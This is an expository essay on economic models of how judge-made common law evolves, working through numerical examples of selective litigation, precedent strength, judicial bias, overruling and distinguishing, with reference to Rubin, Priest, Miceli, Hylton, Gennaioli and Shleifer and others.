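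When conditions keep changing, this delay lowers the average quality of the law. Suppose the two rules take turns being the better one, switching every twenty periods. The better rule is then in force a little under two thirds of the time when β is zero, but only about half the time when β = 0.9, the same as if judges tossed coins and litigation were not selective. So even if Miceli were right that precedent affects only the speed of change, strong precedent could still cancel the benefit of selective litigation.

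Convergence is also less attractive when conditions change. If a rule is absorbing because nobody litigates it, people may start to do so once it causes them trouble. If it is absorbing because judges always uphold it, it will stay in force however harmful it becomes. Entrenchment by failed challenges has nearly the same effect. In the example where each failure halves the next challenger's chances, only about 3 per cent of jurisdictions would ever replace a rule that had already survived five challenges, perhaps rightly each time.

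This complicates Miceli's argument that negligence has lasted because it is efficient. Miceli accepts the legal historian Morton Horwitz's view that nineteenth-century judges adopted negligence to help growing industries, especially railroads, by sparing them the cost of accidents they had taken reasonable care to avoid. That purpose has long passed. Miceli compares the rule to an exaptation, biologists' term for a feature that evolved for one use, or none, and now serves another.

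A slow legal system would also preserve a rule after its purpose had gone, whether or not the rule was efficient. But Miceli mentions that courts moved back toward strict liability for defective products while keeping negligence for most other accidents. This counts against pure inertia, since precedent evidently did not prevent the change, though Miceli notes that some scholars see the change in product law as a move away from efficiency.

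Sudden legal change is not good evidence that the law is adapting to new conditions. In Yee's model, a typical precedent goes through long quiet periods broken by short bursts of litigation, during which its efficiency changes repeatedly. Yee deliberately leaves out social and technological change, so the bursts come entirely from the effects of precedents on neighbouring precedents. A historian who saw such a burst in real law might look for an outside cause that did not exist.

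Some evidence suggests that American courts have become slower to depart from earlier law. *When Common Law Ages* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,976,542 judicial opinions from 1800 to 2000. Each opinion's score is the number of later cases that cited it without citing the precedents it relied on, minus the number that cited both, divided by the number that cited the opinion or any of those precedents. A high score means that later judges treated the opinion as a fresh start. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in public schools, scores 0.33, while *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that had upheld segregation, scores 0.03.

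The average score fell sharply during the nineteenth century and then began to level off. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have too much precedent to reorganize, since the number of cases has grown much faster than the population. Over the full two centuries, jurisdictions with more accumulated cases produced less disruptive opinions. But from 1937 to 2000, the volume of cases has no statistically significant effect in an analysis that also accounts for the Supreme Court's political leanings and divisions. These findings are correlations based on citations, not on how often courts overruled earlier decisions.

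The decline could mean that β has risen, in which case the law now adapts more slowly. But the coin-toss model can produce a similar decline with no change in β. In the earlier example where all thousand jurisdictions start with the worse rule, people litigate less as the better rule spreads, and the number of changes falls from 150 a period toward 75. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often judges uphold challenged rules. That proportion would rise if precedent had become stronger and stay the same if people were only bringing fewer challenges.

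## What the parties' decision to litigate reveals

When judges toss a coin, anything that raises the better rule's share has to come from the litigation rates. The examples so far simply assumed that people litigate the worse rule three times as often. Rubin and Priest gave reasons to expect a difference of this kind, and John Goodman added a related argument in 1978. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

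1. A worse rule costs the people it harms more than it brings the people it benefits.
2. The parties in court bear those costs and gains themselves, or stand in for everyone who does.
3. They cannot avoid the loss by private agreement.
4. A larger loss makes them less willing to settle.

The first premise follows from the definition of "worse". The other three are claims about how people behave, and each is sometimes false.

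### Rubin: both sides expect future cases

In Rubin's 1977 model, the two sides agree about their chances in court. They go to trial because the ruling will affect their later disputes.

Suppose sparks from a railroad's engine burn down a company's grain store. The railroad runs past many other stores, and the company keeps grain beside many other lines, so both expect similar disputes with other people. The existing rule, that railroads do not pay for such fires, is the worse one. If the judge replaces it, the company gains 100 over its future disputes and the railroad loses 60. The judge is as likely to replace the rule as to keep it, and a trial costs each side 7.5.

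| | Worse rule in force | Better rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Side that wants to change the rule | Grain company | Railroad |
| Its gain if the rule changes | 100 | 60 |
| The other side's loss if the rule changes | 60 | 100 |
| Least the challenger would accept to settle | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Most the other side would pay to settle | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

Under the worse rule, a trial is worth ½ × (100 − 60) − 15 = 5 to the two sides together, so no settlement can satisfy both. Under the better rule it is worth ½ × (60 − 100) − 15 = −35, and they settle. (The price of the burnt grain drops out, because one side gains whatever the other loses.)

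In this example people litigate only the worse rule, which is the special condition under which the law converges on the better rule even though judges toss coins. But if the chance of overturning the worse rule fell below 37.5 per cent, as it would with a precedent strength just over 0.25, a trial would no longer be worth its cost and nobody would litigate either rule. At even odds, people would also leave a bad rule alone if it cost them less than 30 more than its rival. The example also leaves out the possibility that after one railroad is paid off, the next will ask for money.

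Rubin argued that if neither party has future cases in mind, they always settle, because a trial only adds costs, and the law stays as it is. If only one party does, it keeps litigating until it gets the precedent it wants, whether or not that precedent is efficient.

Rubin expected the mechanism to work best where the same party is equally likely to be on either side of the next case. A car insurer represents the injured driver in one case and the driver at fault in another, so it wants the rule that costs least overall. Businesses that sue one another for wrongful harm are in a similar position. Rubin cites a study by Elisabeth Landes, who found that car accident rates rose where no-fault insurance replaced the liability system. He takes this as a sign that the older law was better than one alternative, though not as proof that it was efficient. Her finding concerns the quality of the law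 and doesn't show how often anyone challenged it.

Landlords and tenants can usually write their own terms. If courts enforce the lease, the parties can avoid a bad background rule with little more than an extra clause, so they have little reason to challenge the rule in court.

### Priest: worse rules raise the stakes

Priest argued that worse rules lead to larger losses, and that people are more likely to go to trial over larger sums. In his account, trials happen because the two sides disagree about who will win. His version applies even when neither party expects future cases.

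Suppose the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is ten percentage points higher than the defendant's, and a trial would cost them $2,000 in total. They go to court if the sum in dispute is above $20,000, because a tenth of it is then more than the cost of the trial. If the typical loss is $30,000 under the worse rule and $15,000 under the better one, the typical dispute goes to trial only under the worse rule. But a few disputes under the better rule will also go to trial, because the losses are unusually large or the plaintiffs unusually optimistic. Priest's mechanism therefore leads to a mixture of rules, whereas Rubin's can lead to convergence.

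The example holds trial costs fixed, although people tend to spend more on lawyers when more is at stake. If the $30,000 dispute cost $4,000 to try, the parties would settle it too.

### Goodman: the side with more at stake spends more

Goodman argued that the side that would benefit from the better rule spends more on its case, because it has more to gain than the other side has to lose. He assumed that this extra spending improves its chance of winning at least a little.

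In the grain example, suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its stake. The side that favours the better rule then wins 100 times out of 160, or 62.5 per cent. If people litigated both rules equally often, the better rule would end up in 62.5 per cent of jurisdictions. With the three-to-one litigation rates from earlier, its share would rise from 75 to about 83 per cent. Rulings are no longer random with respect to which rule is better, because the side that favours the better rule spends more on its case.

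In *Evolutionary Theories of Common Law Efficiency*, Hirsch (2005) points out several weaknesses in this argument. A lawyer can spend the client's money on changing the law or on proving the facts. A new rule helps everyone in the client's position, including people who paid nothing toward it, while better evidence helps only the client. Precedent also makes the law harder to influence than the findings of fact. Sensible clients may therefore spend most of their money on evidence, which could lead to good outcomes in individual cases without improving the rules. And if courts change the law in small steps, the parties will stop paying for changes once the next step costs more than it is worth to them, which may happen well before the law reaches the better rule.

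Rubin reports a different objection, from the economist Gordon Tullock. If spending on lawsuits pushes judge-made law toward efficiency, spending on lobbying should do the same for legislation, yet economists who admire the common law usually think legislation is inefficient.

### More accidents or more trials

A worse rule may well cause more disputes, as Priest's argument suggests, but the parties may also settle more of them, so its litigation rate is not necessarily higher. Miceli's 2008 model includes both effects.

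In the model, an injurer first decides how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. If an accident happens, the victim knows the size of the loss, but the injurer knows only that it is between zero and a maximum. The injurer then makes a single settlement offer. A low offer costs less if accepted, but more victims will reject it and go to trial. When all losses in the range are equally likely, the injurer's best offer equals their own trial costs.

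With the figures from the earlier table on precedent strength, the offer is therefore 5 under either rule, and a victim refuses it if the expected award minus the cost of a trial is more than 5. At a precedent strength of 0.6, everyone with a loss above 12.5 refuses under strict liability, but only those with a loss above 50 refuse under no liability, so 87.5 per cent of accidents lead to a trial under strict liability and 50 per cent under no liability.

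Now suppose strict liability leads injurers to spend an extra 2 on care each time they meet a potential victim, which reduces accidents from 30 to 20 per hundred meetings. (These figures are new, but they are consistent with injurers in the model choosing whatever is cheapest for them.)

| Per hundred meetings | Strict liability | No liability |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 20 | 30 |
| Trials | 17.5 | 15 |
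| Harm, at an average loss of 50 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Cost of trials | 175 | 150 |
| Extra care | 200 | 0 |
| Total cost | 1,375 | 1,650 |

Strict liability is clearly the better rule, yet people litigate it more often. When judges are evenly divided between the two rules, strict liability ends up in about 46 per cent of jurisdictions, a slightly smaller share than without selective litigation.

Miceli accepts that the two effects can work in opposite directions, but concludes that selection still favours efficiency because a rule that causes more trials also costs society more in legal fees. Those fees are a real cost, but in this example the extra trials under strict liability cost 25, while the accidents it prevents would have cost 500. Selection responds to the number of trials, which can be a small part of what makes a rule good or bad.

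Other versions of the model give different results. If the extra care also halved the size of the losses, more victims would accept the offer, and trials under strict liability would fall to 15, the same as under no liability. If victims can take precautions too, strict liability makes them less careful, because they expect compensation. That narrows the difference in accidents between the two rules and makes it more likely that people litigate more often under strict liability than under no liability.

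### Who can organise a lawsuit

In the grain example, the company in court had as much at stake as everyone on its side put together. In pollution cases, the person in court often has only a small share of their side's stake. Suppose the better rule stops a factory from polluting, and that under the worse rule the factory would gain 60 and each of its hundred neighbours would lose 1. The factory faces one neighbour in court. A trial is worth ½ × (60 − 1) − 15 = 14.5 to the two of them, so the factory challenges the better rule. Once the worse rule is in force, a single neighbour would gain only 1 by changing it, so nobody sues. Because only the better rule is challenged, the law converges on the worse one, through the same process that led to the better rule in the grain example.

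Rubin thinks something like this happened in the nineteenth century. Early in the century, both sides in disputes over pollution and similar nuisances were usually landowners, and the law seems to have been efficient. By the end, the polluters were industrial firms with a lasting interest in the rule, and the law had moved in their favour. (He adds that people may have been willing to put up with the smoke in return for industry, so the change was not necessarily a bad one.)

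Jack Hirshleifer generalized the point in 1982. As Rubin summarizes it in his survey, the law can come to favour whichever side can most easily organize and raise money for lawsuits, regardless of efficiency. If the hundred neighbours could sue together, the stakes would be 100 against 60 again and they would challenge the worse rule. But easier organization also helps groups that want bad rules. Rubin suggested in his 1982 paper that better communications had made interest groups easier to form in the twentieth century, and that this had made both judge-made law and legislation less efficient. His evidence on the courts is thin. Outside parties had submitted arguments in four of six contract cases that he thinks judges decided inefficiently.

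Lawyers also have a lasting interest in the law. In 1994 Rubin and Martin Bailey argued that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern American accident law. In Depoorter and Rubin's account of the reasoning, plaintiffs' lawyers earn more when damages are larger and the law is less certain, and they share information through a national association. A defendant usually cares about only one case. The defendant's lawyer also benefits when the law becomes more expansive, and even insurers gain business in the long run if liability becomes more costly. Consumers, who pay for this through higher prices, are too scattered to organize. If this is right, repeated litigation moves the law toward what benefits lawyers.

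The survey also describes work by Depoorter that questions whether lawsuits change the law only through rulings. In this account, the press and professional journals report an unusually generous settlement, other plaintiffs refuse to accept less, and judges and juries come to see a new kind of claim as normal. The two-rule model does not include this process.

### When one side knows more

In *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (2005), law professor Keith Hylton examines disputes in which only one side knows whether the defendant broke the rule. For example, a doctor may know whether he was careless when his patient does not.

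Suppose half of the doctors whom patients sue were careless, and courts reach the wrong verdict 20 per cent of the time. The patient, who can't tell which kind of doctor this is, estimates the chance of winning at 50 per cent. A careful doctor knows that it is 20 per cent and a careless one knows that it is 80. If the claim is worth $10,000 and a trial costs $2,000 in total, the careful doctor will not pay what the patient wants, and they go to trial. The careless doctor gladly settles. (In Hylton's full model, both sides also make random errors in their estimates, so some careless doctors end up in court.)

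Courts therefore hear mostly cases against careful doctors, and the rulings build up a list of practices that are not negligent. Hylton suggests this may be how American courts came to judge doctors by the customs of their profession. He thinks the process could improve the law, since the people who contribute most to it are well informed and in the right, but he does not claim that it always does.

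The parties' decision to litigate is also informative only if judges are competent. Hylton assumes that a defendant who broke the rule is more likely to lose than one who did not. If courts were wrong half the time, the careful doctor and the careless doctor would both have an even chance of losing, so what they knew about their own conduct would not affect whether they settled.

What parties know about a judge can affect their decision to litigate even when the judge is incompetent. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, argue that people who know which way judges lean may challenge an efficient rule because they expect a sympathetic court to overturn it. They contrast this with Rubin and Priest, though their paper is mainly about why overruling makes the law unstable.

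In the pollution example, suppose precedent is strong enough that the factory has only a 10 per cent chance before an average judge, so a trial is not worth the cost. Before a judge known to side with factories 60 per cent of the time, a trial is worth about 20 to the two sides together, so the factory waits for that judge and then sues. If opponents of both rules behave like this, and each finds a friendly judge equally often, people litigate the better rule as often as the worse one, and selection does not improve the law. In the grain example, however, the parties never litigate the better rule, no matter how friendly the judge is to the railroad. The grain company has more to lose than the railroad has to gain, so a friendlier judge only raises the price of the settlement.

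In 2003, Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi proposed a version of this search in which only plaintiffs choose where to sue. Plaintiffs take doubtful claims to judges who tend to favour plaintiffs, so those judges get more chances to make new law than judges who favour defendants. As Depoorter and Rubin explain, the law can then gradually come to favour plaintiffs even when both sides have an equal interest in future cases.

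Hylton expects an advantage of this kind to be temporary, because a side that keeps losing will learn what the judges are like. He allows for an exception when local lawyers face an out-of-state company that rarely appears in that court.

### Evidence on which rules people litigate

To test the premise directly, someone would have to identify a better and a worse rule and compare how often people litigate each. They would have to divide the number of trials over each rule by the number of jurisdictions that had it, because the two rules produce equal numbers of trials in the coin-toss model's steady state.

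The legal scholar Jeffrey Stake proposed the fee tail as a historical example. This form of ownership kept land in a family by passing it from each holder to the next generation. According to Hirsch's comment on Stake's article, Stake considered the fee tail inefficient and thought that selective litigation may have helped to end it, but he also acknowledged that it was very popular. Hirsch suggests that landowners enjoyed controlling their property after death and being remembered for it. If so, it is less obvious that the fee tail was the worse rule, since those satisfactions count as benefits. Legislation also played a part in the fee tail's history, so it is hard to know how much lawsuits contributed to its end.

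Hirsch has more general doubts, because the highest court in most American jurisdictions chooses its cases and turns away repetitive ones. Suppose lower courts saw thirty challenges to the worse rule and ten to the better one. If the highest court agreed to hear one of each, the difference in litigation rates would disappear in the only court that could overrule either rule.

Hirsch also lists psychological reasons why people may misjudge whether to sue. They overvalue rights they already have, overestimate their chances, and keep spending because they have already spent so much. He thinks these errors are mostly noise, which may slow the drift toward efficiency but would not stop it. In the two-rule model, though, they also reduce the better rule's eventual share. If such errors add 0.3 to both litigation rates, raising them from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the law changes faster, but the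 better rule's share settles at 60 per cent instead of 75.

Hirsch's evidence is that common-law rules vary between jurisdictions. Unless local conditions differ, at most one of the competing rules can be the most efficient. This is a good argument against convergence but a weak one against improvement. Under the coin-toss model, too, jurisdictions would have different rules while the better one spreads.

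Miceli's account of why negligence survived depends on an inference about litigation rates. Under strict liability, a driver who expects full compensation has less reason to look both ways at a railroad crossing. Under negligence, the railroad takes reasonable care to avoid paying, and the driver is careful too because he bears any remaining loss. Miceli concludes from this that negligence cases should reach court less often, but he has no case counts to support this. Fewer accidents need not mean fewer trials, as he shows in his own 2008 model, and under negligence the parties can also dispute whether the injurer took enough care.

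In Hylton's court data on defective products, plaintiffs won 57 per cent of the time when they sued for breach of contract and 25 per cent when they sued in tort. He attributes the gap to what each side knows. Manufacturers know more about whether a design was careless, while consumers know more about how they used a product and whether it did what the seller promised. Manufacturers' greater interest in precedent would not explain the gap, because it should help them in both kinds of case. This supports the idea that information affects which disputes go to trial, but it does not show whether people litigate worse rules more often.

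### Cheaper trials and better predictions

If AI tools made lawsuits cheaper or rulings easier to predict, the effect on the law would depend on which of these mechanisms was at work.

In the grain example, cutting the joint cost of a trial from 15 to 5 would help the better rule. People would challenge the worse rule even if their chance of success was as low as 12.5 per cent, but would still settle under the better rule. In the example for Priest's mechanism, halving the cost to $1,000 would send the typical dispute to trial under either rule, removing the difference between them. If accident rates stayed the same in the example from Miceli's model, cutting the joint cost from 10 to 2 would raise strict liability's share from 46 to about 58 per cent, because victims under no liability would settle fewer of their claims.

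Better predictions would make no difference in Rubin's model, where the parties already agree about the odds of winning. In Priest's model they would end litigation, since parties who agree about the odds and have no stake in future cases always settle. Better predictions about individual judges would also help parties find a sympathetic one.

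## Noise, bias and judges who favour the worse rule

The judges in most of the examples so far have tossed coins. Real judges probably do better than a coin on some questions, but on others they may do worse because they misunderstand the facts or favour the worse rule.

Judge accuracy, q, is the probability that a ruling leaves the better rule, G, in force, whichever rule was in force before. A judge who hears a case under the worse rule, B, replaces it with probability q, and a judge who hears a case under G replaces it with probability 1 − q. With these values, Miceli's steady-state formula becomes

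s_G = a_B q / (a_B q + a_G (1 − q))

The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the number of jurisdictions with G for each one with B:

s_G / (1 − s_G) = (a_B / a_G) × (q / (1 − q))

The long-run odds are the product of a_B / a_G, which litigants determine, and q / (1 − q), which judges determine. The table uses the earlier litigation rates of 0.3 for B and 0.1 for G. The last column shows the result with the same judges but without selective litigation.

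| Judge accuracy (q) | q / (1 − q) | Share of G with selective litigation | Share of G with equal litigation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 25% | 10% |

With neutral judges, G could reach 95 per cent only if people litigated the worse rule 19 times as often as the better one. If they litigate it only three times as often, G reaches 95 per cent when judges are right about 86 per cent of the time. At that same ratio, judges who were right 99 per cent of the time would bring G to 99.7 per cent, still short of convergence.

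The two factors are separate only if the judges' accuracy does not affect who goes to court. In the earlier grain example, nobody litigates either rule once the chance of overturning the worse one falls below 37.5 per cent. Judges who favoured the worse rule would then have no chance to restore it where it had been replaced, and the law would stay as it was.

### Noise and two kinds of bias

Noise is error that favours neither rule. A judge who understands one dispute in five and guesses at the rest has an accuracy, q, of 0.2 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6. More guessing brings q closer to one half but never below it, so noise alone cannot push the better rule's share below 75 per cent in the example.

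Bias toward a party is harder to classify. A judge who sympathizes with injured people finds for plaintiffs, which in the accident model means favouring strict liability. In the earlier figures, strict liability was the better rule for $500 accidents and no liability was better for $300 ones, so this judge is always right about the first activity and always wrong about the second.

Judges who lean towards one side can produce worse law than judges who toss coins, even if both are right half the time overall. Suppose strict liability is the better rule for half of all activities, and judges find for plaintiffs in 80 per cent of cases. They are then right 80 per cent of the time when strict liability is better and 20 per cent of the time when it is worse. With the usual litigation rates, the better rule ends up in 92 per cent of jurisdictions for the first group of activities and 43 per cent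 for the second. The average is about 68 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for judges who toss coins. If judges always found for plaintiffs, the average would be 50 per cent, and selective litigation would not improve the law.

Bias against the better rule means that q is below one half for that rule. "Bias" here refers only to the direction of the rulings, measured against total social cost. It need not involve a mistake, since a judge may reasonably care more about who bears a loss than about the total.

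### When bias defeats selective litigation

Priest argued in 1977 that better rules would come to predominate even under judges hostile to efficiency. Miceli (2009), in *Legal Change*, found that this depends on how strong the hostility is. Depoorter and Rubin report his finding that bias can prevent selective litigation from improving the law if the fraction of judges biased against the better rule exceeds the probability that a litigated case involves the worse one.

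The condition takes only a few lines to derive in the two-rule model. Let h be the fraction of judges who always rule for B, while the rest always rule for G. Let r be the probability that a litigated case involves B. G loses a jurisdiction when a case involves G and comes before a hostile judge, which happens in (1 − r)h of litigated cases. It gains one when a case involves B and comes before a friendly judge, which happens in r(1 − h) of them. The better rule's share therefore falls if

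(1 − r)h > r(1 − h)

Both sides contain −rh, so this reduces to h > r.

Suppose that 500 jurisdictions have the better rule, G, and 500 have the worse rule, B. In one period, 50 cases arise under G and 150 under B, so r, the share of cases that arise under B, is 75 per cent. If 60 per cent of judges are hostile to G, it loses 30 jurisdictions and gains 60, so the law improves even though most judges oppose G. If 80 per cent are hostile, G loses 40 and gains 30, and the law gets worse.

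The value of r changes as the law does. To find out whether bias will leave the worse rule in the majority, we have to apply the condition using the value of r when the two rules are equally common. In the example that is 75 per cent, so Priest's claim holds until three quarters of the bench is hostile (the row of the table where q is 0.25). If 900 jurisdictions already have G, 90 cases arise under G and only 30 under B, so r is 25 per cent. With the bench that is 60 per cent hostile, the better rule then loses 54 jurisdictions and gains 12. Its share falls toward two thirds, where r is 60 per cent and gains equal losses.

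Miceli shows in the 2010 paper that when all judges favour one rule, the law converges on it as long as people sometimes litigate the other. Litigation rates then don't affect which rule the law ends up with. Posner's original hypothesis is the case in which all judges favour the efficient rule. Miceli thinks the nineteenth-century rise of negligence fits the same pattern.

Miceli's 2009 paper values binding precedent because it restrains biased judges. In the two-rule model, with fixed litigation rates, precedent can only delay their effect. Suppose G is in force in 75 per cent of jurisdictions when judges with an accuracy of 0.1 take over for ten periods. Without precedent, G's share falls to 39 per cent. With a precedent strength of 0.9, it falls only to 69 per cent. If coin-toss judges then return for ten periods, the share recovers to 71 per cent without precedent but only to 70 per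 cent with it, because strong precedent slows the recovery as well as the decline.

### Judges who overrule one another

If each case goes to a judge at random, a bench divided equally between supporters of G and supporters of B has the same long-run effect as judges who decide by coin toss, and each court's law reverses just as often. But with the divided bench, someone who knew which judge had the case could predict every ruling, which is why parties search for sympathetic courts.

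The two-rule model treats every judge who dislikes a rule as equally willing to replace it. Gennaioli and Shleifer let willingness depend on how much the judge dislikes it. In their model, a dog has bitten a man, and the law sets a threshold, from 0 to 1, for how aggressive a dog must be before its owner is liable for not keeping it on a leash. A low threshold favours victims and a high one favours owners. Each judge has a preferred threshold, and replacing the existing one costs an amount of effort k, whatever the size of the change. A judge overrules the precedent when

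(existing threshold − preferred threshold)² ≥ 2k

As a new illustration, suppose the efficient threshold is 0.5 and k is 0.05, so a judge overrules only when the gap is at least 0.32. Some judges prefer the efficient threshold, and the rest are split equally between those who favour victims and those who favour owners.

The law becomes less stable as judges become more polarized. If the partisans prefer thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, no judge cares enough to overrule another, and the first judge's threshold lasts forever. If they prefer 0.3 and 0.7, the two camps overrule each other, but neither overrules the unbiased judges or is overruled by them, so the law is stable only if an unbiased judge gets the first case. If they prefer 0.1 and 0.9, all three groups overrule one another, and the law moves among three thresholds indefinitely.

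This overruling does not improve the law on average. Two judges' preferences differ by the same amount whichever of them rules first, so an unbiased judge who would overrule a partisan can expect the partisan to overrule him too. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that expected losses are the same whether overruling is effortless or so difficult that it never happens.

The exception is when unbiased judges are more willing to overrule than partisans are. If k were only 0.01 for the unbiased judges, they would overrule whenever the gap was at least 0.14. They would replace 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.5, and the partisans, who still need a gap of 0.32, would leave 0.5 in place. The law would converge on the efficient threshold even if very few judges were unbiased. But Gennaioli and Shleifer also cite a study of the United States Supreme Court by Saul Brenner and Marc Stier, which found that extreme justices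 were more likely than centrist ones to vote against precedent, the opposite of what the exception requires.

### Whether eccentricities balance

The American judge Benjamin Cardozo was more hopeful. He wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another", and he thought that friction between different minds produced steadier and better law than any one of them would make alone.

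The economists Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez reached a similar conclusion in *Case Law versus Statute Law* (2008). Their judges also have different preferences, but precedent partly binds them, and the law evolves toward more efficient and more predictable rules. This result differs from that of the overruling model in large part because judges in the two models treat precedents they dislike differently. If a judge can replace a precedent outright, the law jumps between the preferences of successive judges, but if he can move the law only part of the way, the law averages those preferences.

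Gennaioli and Shleifer include a version of this averaging in their own paper, in which bigger changes cost the judge more effort. Each new threshold is then

new threshold = w × old threshold + (1 − w) × preferred threshold

where w is larger when change is more costly. Suppose half the judges prefer 0.2 and half prefer 0.8. If w is zero, the law is always 0.3 away from the efficient threshold of 0.5. If w is 0.9, each judge moves the law a tenth of the way toward his own view, and its typical distance from 0.5 falls to about 0.07.

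The law is now close to 0.5 because 0.5 is the centre of the judges' preferences. If they preferred 0.4 and 1.0 instead, it would stay just as close to 0.7. Averaging of this kind brings the law to the efficient rule only if judges' preferences are centred on that rule. Individual judges can be biased, but their biases have to cancel out. Ponzetto and Fernandez's result therefore depends on Cardozo's claim that they do, which might not hold if all the judges came from the same profession or social class.

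Averaging is useful even when the judges' average preferred threshold is inefficient. In the model, the social loss from a threshold grows with the square of its distance from the efficient one. With judges who prefer 0.4 and 1.0, raising w from zero to 0.9 cuts the average loss by about two thirds, because it removes almost all of the fluctuation but leaves the shared bias.

Gennaioli and Shleifer interpret the same equation more pessimistically, because the law still doesn't converge on the efficient threshold unless every judge is unbiased. The dispute is partly about whether improvement is enough. The kind of rule also matters. Judges can compromise on a threshold or a sum of money, but there is no midpoint between strict liability and no liability, so a divided bench keeps switching between the two, even if precedent slows the changes.

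Differences among judges may do more good when judges distinguish precedents instead of overruling them. In *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006), the first judge to decide a dog-bite case sets a threshold based only on how aggressive the dog was. A later judge must respect that threshold but can also consider whether the bite happened on a crowded playground or in an empty forest.

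Suppose aggressiveness and crowding both range evenly from 0 to 1, and a leash is worth its cost whenever the two add up to at least 1. A rule that looks only at aggressiveness, with a threshold of 0.5, gives the wrong answer in 25 per cent of situations. A later judge can hold owners of gentle dogs liable in the most crowded quarter of places, and excuse owners of aggressive dogs in the emptiest quarter. The combined rule is wrong in only 12.5 per cent of situations. (The percentages are new arithmetic from the model.)

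Gennaioli and Shleifer prove what they call the Cardozo Theorem, that distinguishing precedents improves the law on average even when judges have strong personal agendas. A biased judge who distinguishes a precedent still brings a relevant fact into the law. But the result holds only on average, and a determined judge can use distinguishing to remove most of a rule's effect. If the first precedent made every owner liable, a later judge could accept it in principle but confine liability to the most crowded places imaginable, leaving almost no one liable.

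### When a divided bench settles on one rule

Judges may also give way to one another because they want later judges to follow them. Whitman (2000), in *Evolution of the Common Law and the Emergence of Compromise*, asks when this is enough to stop the law from oscillating. As Depoorter and Rubin describe the model, a judge gets satisfaction from announcing the rule he prefers, and gains reputation if the next judge upholds the decision or loses it if the next judge rejects it. When judges are not too divided, the law converges on a single rule, because even those who dislike it expect their successors to reject anything else. When judges are more divided, the law oscillates.

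A judge who prefers the minority rule may conform when the majority is large but not when it is small, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a judge gains 1 from announcing the rule he prefers, gains 1 if his successor approves of his ruling, and loses 1 if his successor rejects it. Suppose also that nine judges in ten prefer one rule and that the next judge will rule as he likes. A dissenter can expect 1 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 from announcing the minority rule and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from following the majority, so he conforms. If the judges are divided 60 to 40, he can expect 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 from announcing the minority rule and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from conforming, so he announces the rule he prefers.

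Concern for reputation therefore strengthens whatever a large majority of judges already believes. If nine judges in ten favour the better rule, conformity raises accuracy from 0.9 to 1 and the better rule's share from 96 per cent to 100. If nine in ten favour the worse rule, conformity removes the remaining good rulings, and the better rule's share falls from 25 per cent to zero.

Gennaioli and Shleifer find something similar when they let judges in the overruling model look ahead. If preferences are spread evenly over the scale, judges near either end choose less extreme thresholds than they would like, to make their precedents last longer. But they move toward the middle of the judges' range of preferences, regardless of where the efficient threshold is. If the efficient threshold is near one end, an unbiased judge has a reason to move away from it.

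### Why careful judges may rule at random

Judges whose rulings look random may still be competent. In *The Judging Game*, Katz and Sandroni (2022) divide disputes into easy ones, where the arguments clearly favour one side, and hard ones, where the arguments are evenly balanced. These include arguments about policy as well as existing law.

If judges study the arguments, both sides can predict the outcome of an easy case, so they settle it. A hard case goes to court when one side thinks the judge leans its way and the other side does not. The judge then finds that the arguments cancel out, so he falls back on the opinion he started with. If he had no prior leaning, he in effect picks the winner at random, but if he started out even 51 per cent inclined toward plaintiffs, he will find for the plaintiff in every hard case.

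A judge who noticed this might stop bothering with the arguments. But once litigants found out, they would start bringing easy cases to court, and the judge would get many of them wrong. Katz and Sandroni call this the paradox of open methods. Its solution is an equilibrium in which judges study the merits only some of the time, with probability

1 − 4c/U

where c is each side's cost of going to court and U is the amount in dispute. For a $10,000 claim that costs each side $1,000 to try, the probability is 60 per cent.

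The effort of studying a case does not appear in the formula. When studying becomes easier, litigants expect judges to do more of it, so they settle more of the easy cases, until judges have no more reason to study than before. The mix of cases in court changes instead. If the effort is a twentieth as unpleasant to a judge as making an avoidable mistake, and most judges are unbiased, only about one litigated case in ten is easy. As the effort becomes trivial, nearly every case in court is hard and an unbiased judge rules at random nearly all the time, which in this model is a sign that the court is working well.

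Katz and Sandroni describe what rational judges would do under suitable conditions, and they do not claim that real judges decide every case this way. If they are even partly right, judges who would decide most disputes correctly can still be right in close to half of the cases that are litigated. Their ability to decide the other disputes correctly may not improve the law, because when everyone can see that a judge would throw out a bad rule, the parties settle on that basis.

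### Evidence on ideology and error

Most research on judicial bias compares judges' votes with an outside measure of their politics, such as party affiliation. Depoorter and Rubin's survey reports a strong relationship between ideology and votes on the United States Supreme Court, and evidence of a relationship in the federal appeals and trial courts. The relationship is clearest on prominent issues such as civil rights and weaker in fields such as tax and securities law. Studies of state courts find a weaker relationship and sometimes none, but they often have to rely on cruder measures of judges' beliefs.

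American accident and contract law comes mostly from state courts, but the evidence of ideological voting is strongest for courts and subjects different from those the models describe. It would be a mistake to use a figure from Supreme Court votes on civil rights as the value of h for negligence.

The research more directly supports the idea that precedent binds some judges weakly. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who found that Supreme Court justices who had voted against a new rule did not change their votes once it became precedent. They also mention studies of federal appeals court panels, whose members sometimes converge on the majority's bias instead of meeting in the middle. This is closer to Whitman's conformity than to Cardozo's balance.

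None of these comparisons measures accuracy, but a difference between groups of judges limits how high it can be. Suppose two equally large groups hear similar cases, and one finds for plaintiffs 20 percentage points more often. The groups would then disagree about at least a fifth of the cases. If each of those cases has a right answer, one group is wrong about it. Since each group decides half the cases, at least 10 per cent of all rulings are wrong, and average accuracy is at most 0.9. We can't tell from the gap which group is mistaken, and accuracy could be far lower.

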